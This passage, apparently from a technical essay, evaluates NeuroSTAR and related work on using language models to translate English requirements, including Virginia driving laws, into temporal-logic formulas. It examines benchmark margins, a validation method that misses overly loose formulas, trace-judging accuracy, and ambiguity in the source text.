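NeuroSTAR came first or tied for first on every collection except the filtered SynthNL, where it came third. AdaRule and LfF sometimes got the names of the propositions wrong, whereas NeuroSTAR and few-shot prompting receive those names as input. Few-shot prompting is therefore the fairer comparison for NeuroSTAR.

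The strict collections are small, with about 84 and 49 sentences, judging from the reported percentages. NeuroSTAR's lead over few-shot prompting is two or three sentences in the first and one in the second.

Even this small gain may not come from the traces. The few-shot figure is an average over the four generators, and picking the formula that most of them agree on might beat that average. NeuroSTAR also sends invalid formulas back for repair and shows each generator the other candidates, which could also account for some of the gain. Saha and colleagues didn't test the system without the judged traces, so we don't know how much the traces contribute. They can't have contributed much on the filtered ConfoNL. When Saha and colleagues compared the generators' formulas there, all four were equivalent for 86.7% of the sentences. In such cases NeuroSTAR stops without judging any traces, even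 if all four formulas are wrong.

### Virginia driving law

Distinguishing traces are more useful when the candidate formulas disagree. Saha and colleagues therefore tested 108 sections of the Virginia driving code that apply to self-driving cars. The code's sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for a ConfoNL sentence, and none of the 108 had a reference formula. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the list of 352 propositions. The four generators produced equivalent formulas for only 25% of the sections.

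NeuroSTAR converged on 107 of the 108, and in every case it reached a formula equivalent to the final one by the eighth round. In each round it could show the judge up to ten traces from each of the eight difference automata, far more than most people would be willing to read.

To check the results, the researchers took, for each formula, a shortest trace that violated it and asked whether that trace also violated the law. Two of them judged each trace, with a third if they disagreed, and the judges were told to answer yes only if they were sure. One formula had no violating trace because it was true on every trace. Of the other 106, 89 passed.

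A correct formula passes this test unless the raters make a mistake or are unsure, because every trace it rejects is illegal. But many wrong formulas pass too. Suppose again that the robot's owner means B. The trace {p}, a pickup with no delivery, is a shortest violation of all four formulas in the NeuroSTAR example above, and B forbids it, so all four pass. A would pass whichever violating trace the program chose, because B rejects every trace that A rejects. The test uses only traces that the formula rejects, so it can't detect that a formula is too loose.

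One of the formulas that Saha and colleagues present as a success has this problem. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on, and to stay there until it has passed. NeuroSTAR's formula requires the driver to stop "eventually", with no deadline, so a driver who pulls over only after the emergency vehicle has passed satisfies it. The shortest violating trace doesn't reveal the missing deadline. It has a single step, in which the emergency vehicle approaches, no officer is directing traffic and the driver hasn't pulled over.

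A missing proposition can also hide an error. The section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of behaviour, such as speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR reduced it to a formula that forbids "aggressive driving" at every step. A trace in which the car drives aggressively clearly violates the law, but it doesn't show whether the program would count following too closely as aggressive.

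The researchers could have tested whether the formulas were too loose by also rating traces that each formula accepts, which they suggest for future work. They report no result for plain few-shot prompting on the driving code, so we can't tell from the 89 passes whether NeuroSTAR's rounds of revision improved the formulas.

### Is judging a trace easier than writing a formula?

NeuroSTAR's design assumes that language models are better at judging individual traces than at writing a whole specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made the same assumption after early trials. When they asked a language model for a whole automaton, the result had little to do with the task, so they asked only about individual traces.

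Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, measured both skills in seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. For writing, the models translated English sentences into LTL. For judging, they decided whether a trace satisfied a given formula. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the written formulas were equivalent to the reference. The share of correct judgments depended on the prompt:

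| Prompt | Satisfying traces | Violating traces | Known, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief instructions | 56% | 59% | 15% |
| Grammar, definitions and examples | 64% | 71% | 36% |
| Formulas and traces written as Python code | 78% | 81% | 59% |

Guessing gets half the traces right but almost never produces a correct formula. The last column corrects for this by assuming that a model answers some traces correctly without guessing and guesses the rest. On that assumption, models given brief instructions answered only 15% of the traces without guessing, which does not suggest that judging is easy. The Python prompt also helped with writing formulas, raising the strongest models to just over 61%, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 100% on traces with the same kind of prompt.

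Unlike the people in the trace surveys, the models did better on violating traces than on satisfying ones. They had trouble with deeply nested operators, and often misjudged traces for XXXXF x, which only requires x to be true at some point from the fifth step on. The models were also unreliable at constructing traces that satisfy or violate a formula, so a solver is a better choice for that task.

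These results don't settle the question for a query loop, where the judge has to compare a trace with an English sentence. Danso and colleagues' models compared traces with formulas, a task that a short program can do without error. A model could do that perfectly and still misunderstand an English phrase such as "until the parcel arrives".

The more relevant experiment would be easy to run, because the collections used to test NeuroSTAR have reference formulas that a program could use to score every verdict the judge gave. Saha and colleagues report no such score. Their few-shot results suggest that newer models rarely need the help on short, clear sentences, for which they wrote a correct formula more than 90% of the time. The models agreed much less on the driving laws, and nobody has measured how accurately a model judges traces against such texts.

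### What the text leaves out

A language model, however capable, can't recover an intention that the text doesn't express. For example, ConfoNL contains the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." A strict reading of "first" forbids the robot from visiting AP2 before AP1, while a looser reading allows it. The trace {b}; {a}; {b}, where a and b stand for being at AP1 and AP2, is therefore acceptable only on the looser reading. The person who gave the instruction could probably say at once whether they meant to allow this trace, but a model can only guess.

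Saha and colleagues removed 60 sentences with this kind of ambiguity from ConfoNL and SynthNL. Without them, NeuroSTAR's accuracy on SynthNL rose from 75.8% to 100%. If both figures come from the same run, NeuroSTAR matched the reference on only 23 of the 46 sentences removed from SynthNL, no better than guessing between two readings. The strict collections therefore exclude many of the sentences for which asking a person would be most useful.

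A user can also forget to mention a rule, as in Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' grid task, where the instructions omit the rule that the robot must dry off before charging. A model given only those instructions has no basis for rejecting a trace in which a wet robot goes straight to the charger. The missing rule shows up in a demonstration, where the robot detours to dry off after wind pushes it into water. Neither the text nor the demonstrations alone were enough to find the right automaton consistently.

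Sometimes the text has no recoverable meaning. The tests of *LTLGuard* included the requirement "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", which its developers couldn't work out even with the reference formula. A model asked whether a trace satisfies such a requirement will still answer yes or no.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. Prasad and colleagues argue that using one model to check another doesn't help if the request itself is wrong or the models share a misconception. In NeuroSTAR, Kimi K2.5 judged traces that separated its own formulas from Gemini's, so if it misread a sentence when writing a formula, it was likely to misread it again when judging the traces.

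Feedback can also lead a model to the wrong specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote specifications for both correct and faulty programs. Feedback helped when the program was correct, but when it was faulty, the models had difficulty telling a specification that matched the requirement from one that only matched the program's behaviour. In a test on 557 programs, the specifications were worse than chance at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

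A language model can safely learn from counterexamples if they come from a source with access to the target, like the oracle that answers equivalence queries in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026). NeuroSTAR's judge, however, has access only to the text that the generators had.

A program could still let a model judge the traces that the text clearly covers and send the others to the person. NeuroSTAR's judge can only answer yes or no. If it could also answer "unsure", as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' model can, the program could send the person only the traces that got that answer. This works only if the model answers "unsure" when the text is unclear. If it considers only the strict reading of "first", it will answer "no" to {b}; {a}; {b}, and the program will never ask the person about that trace.
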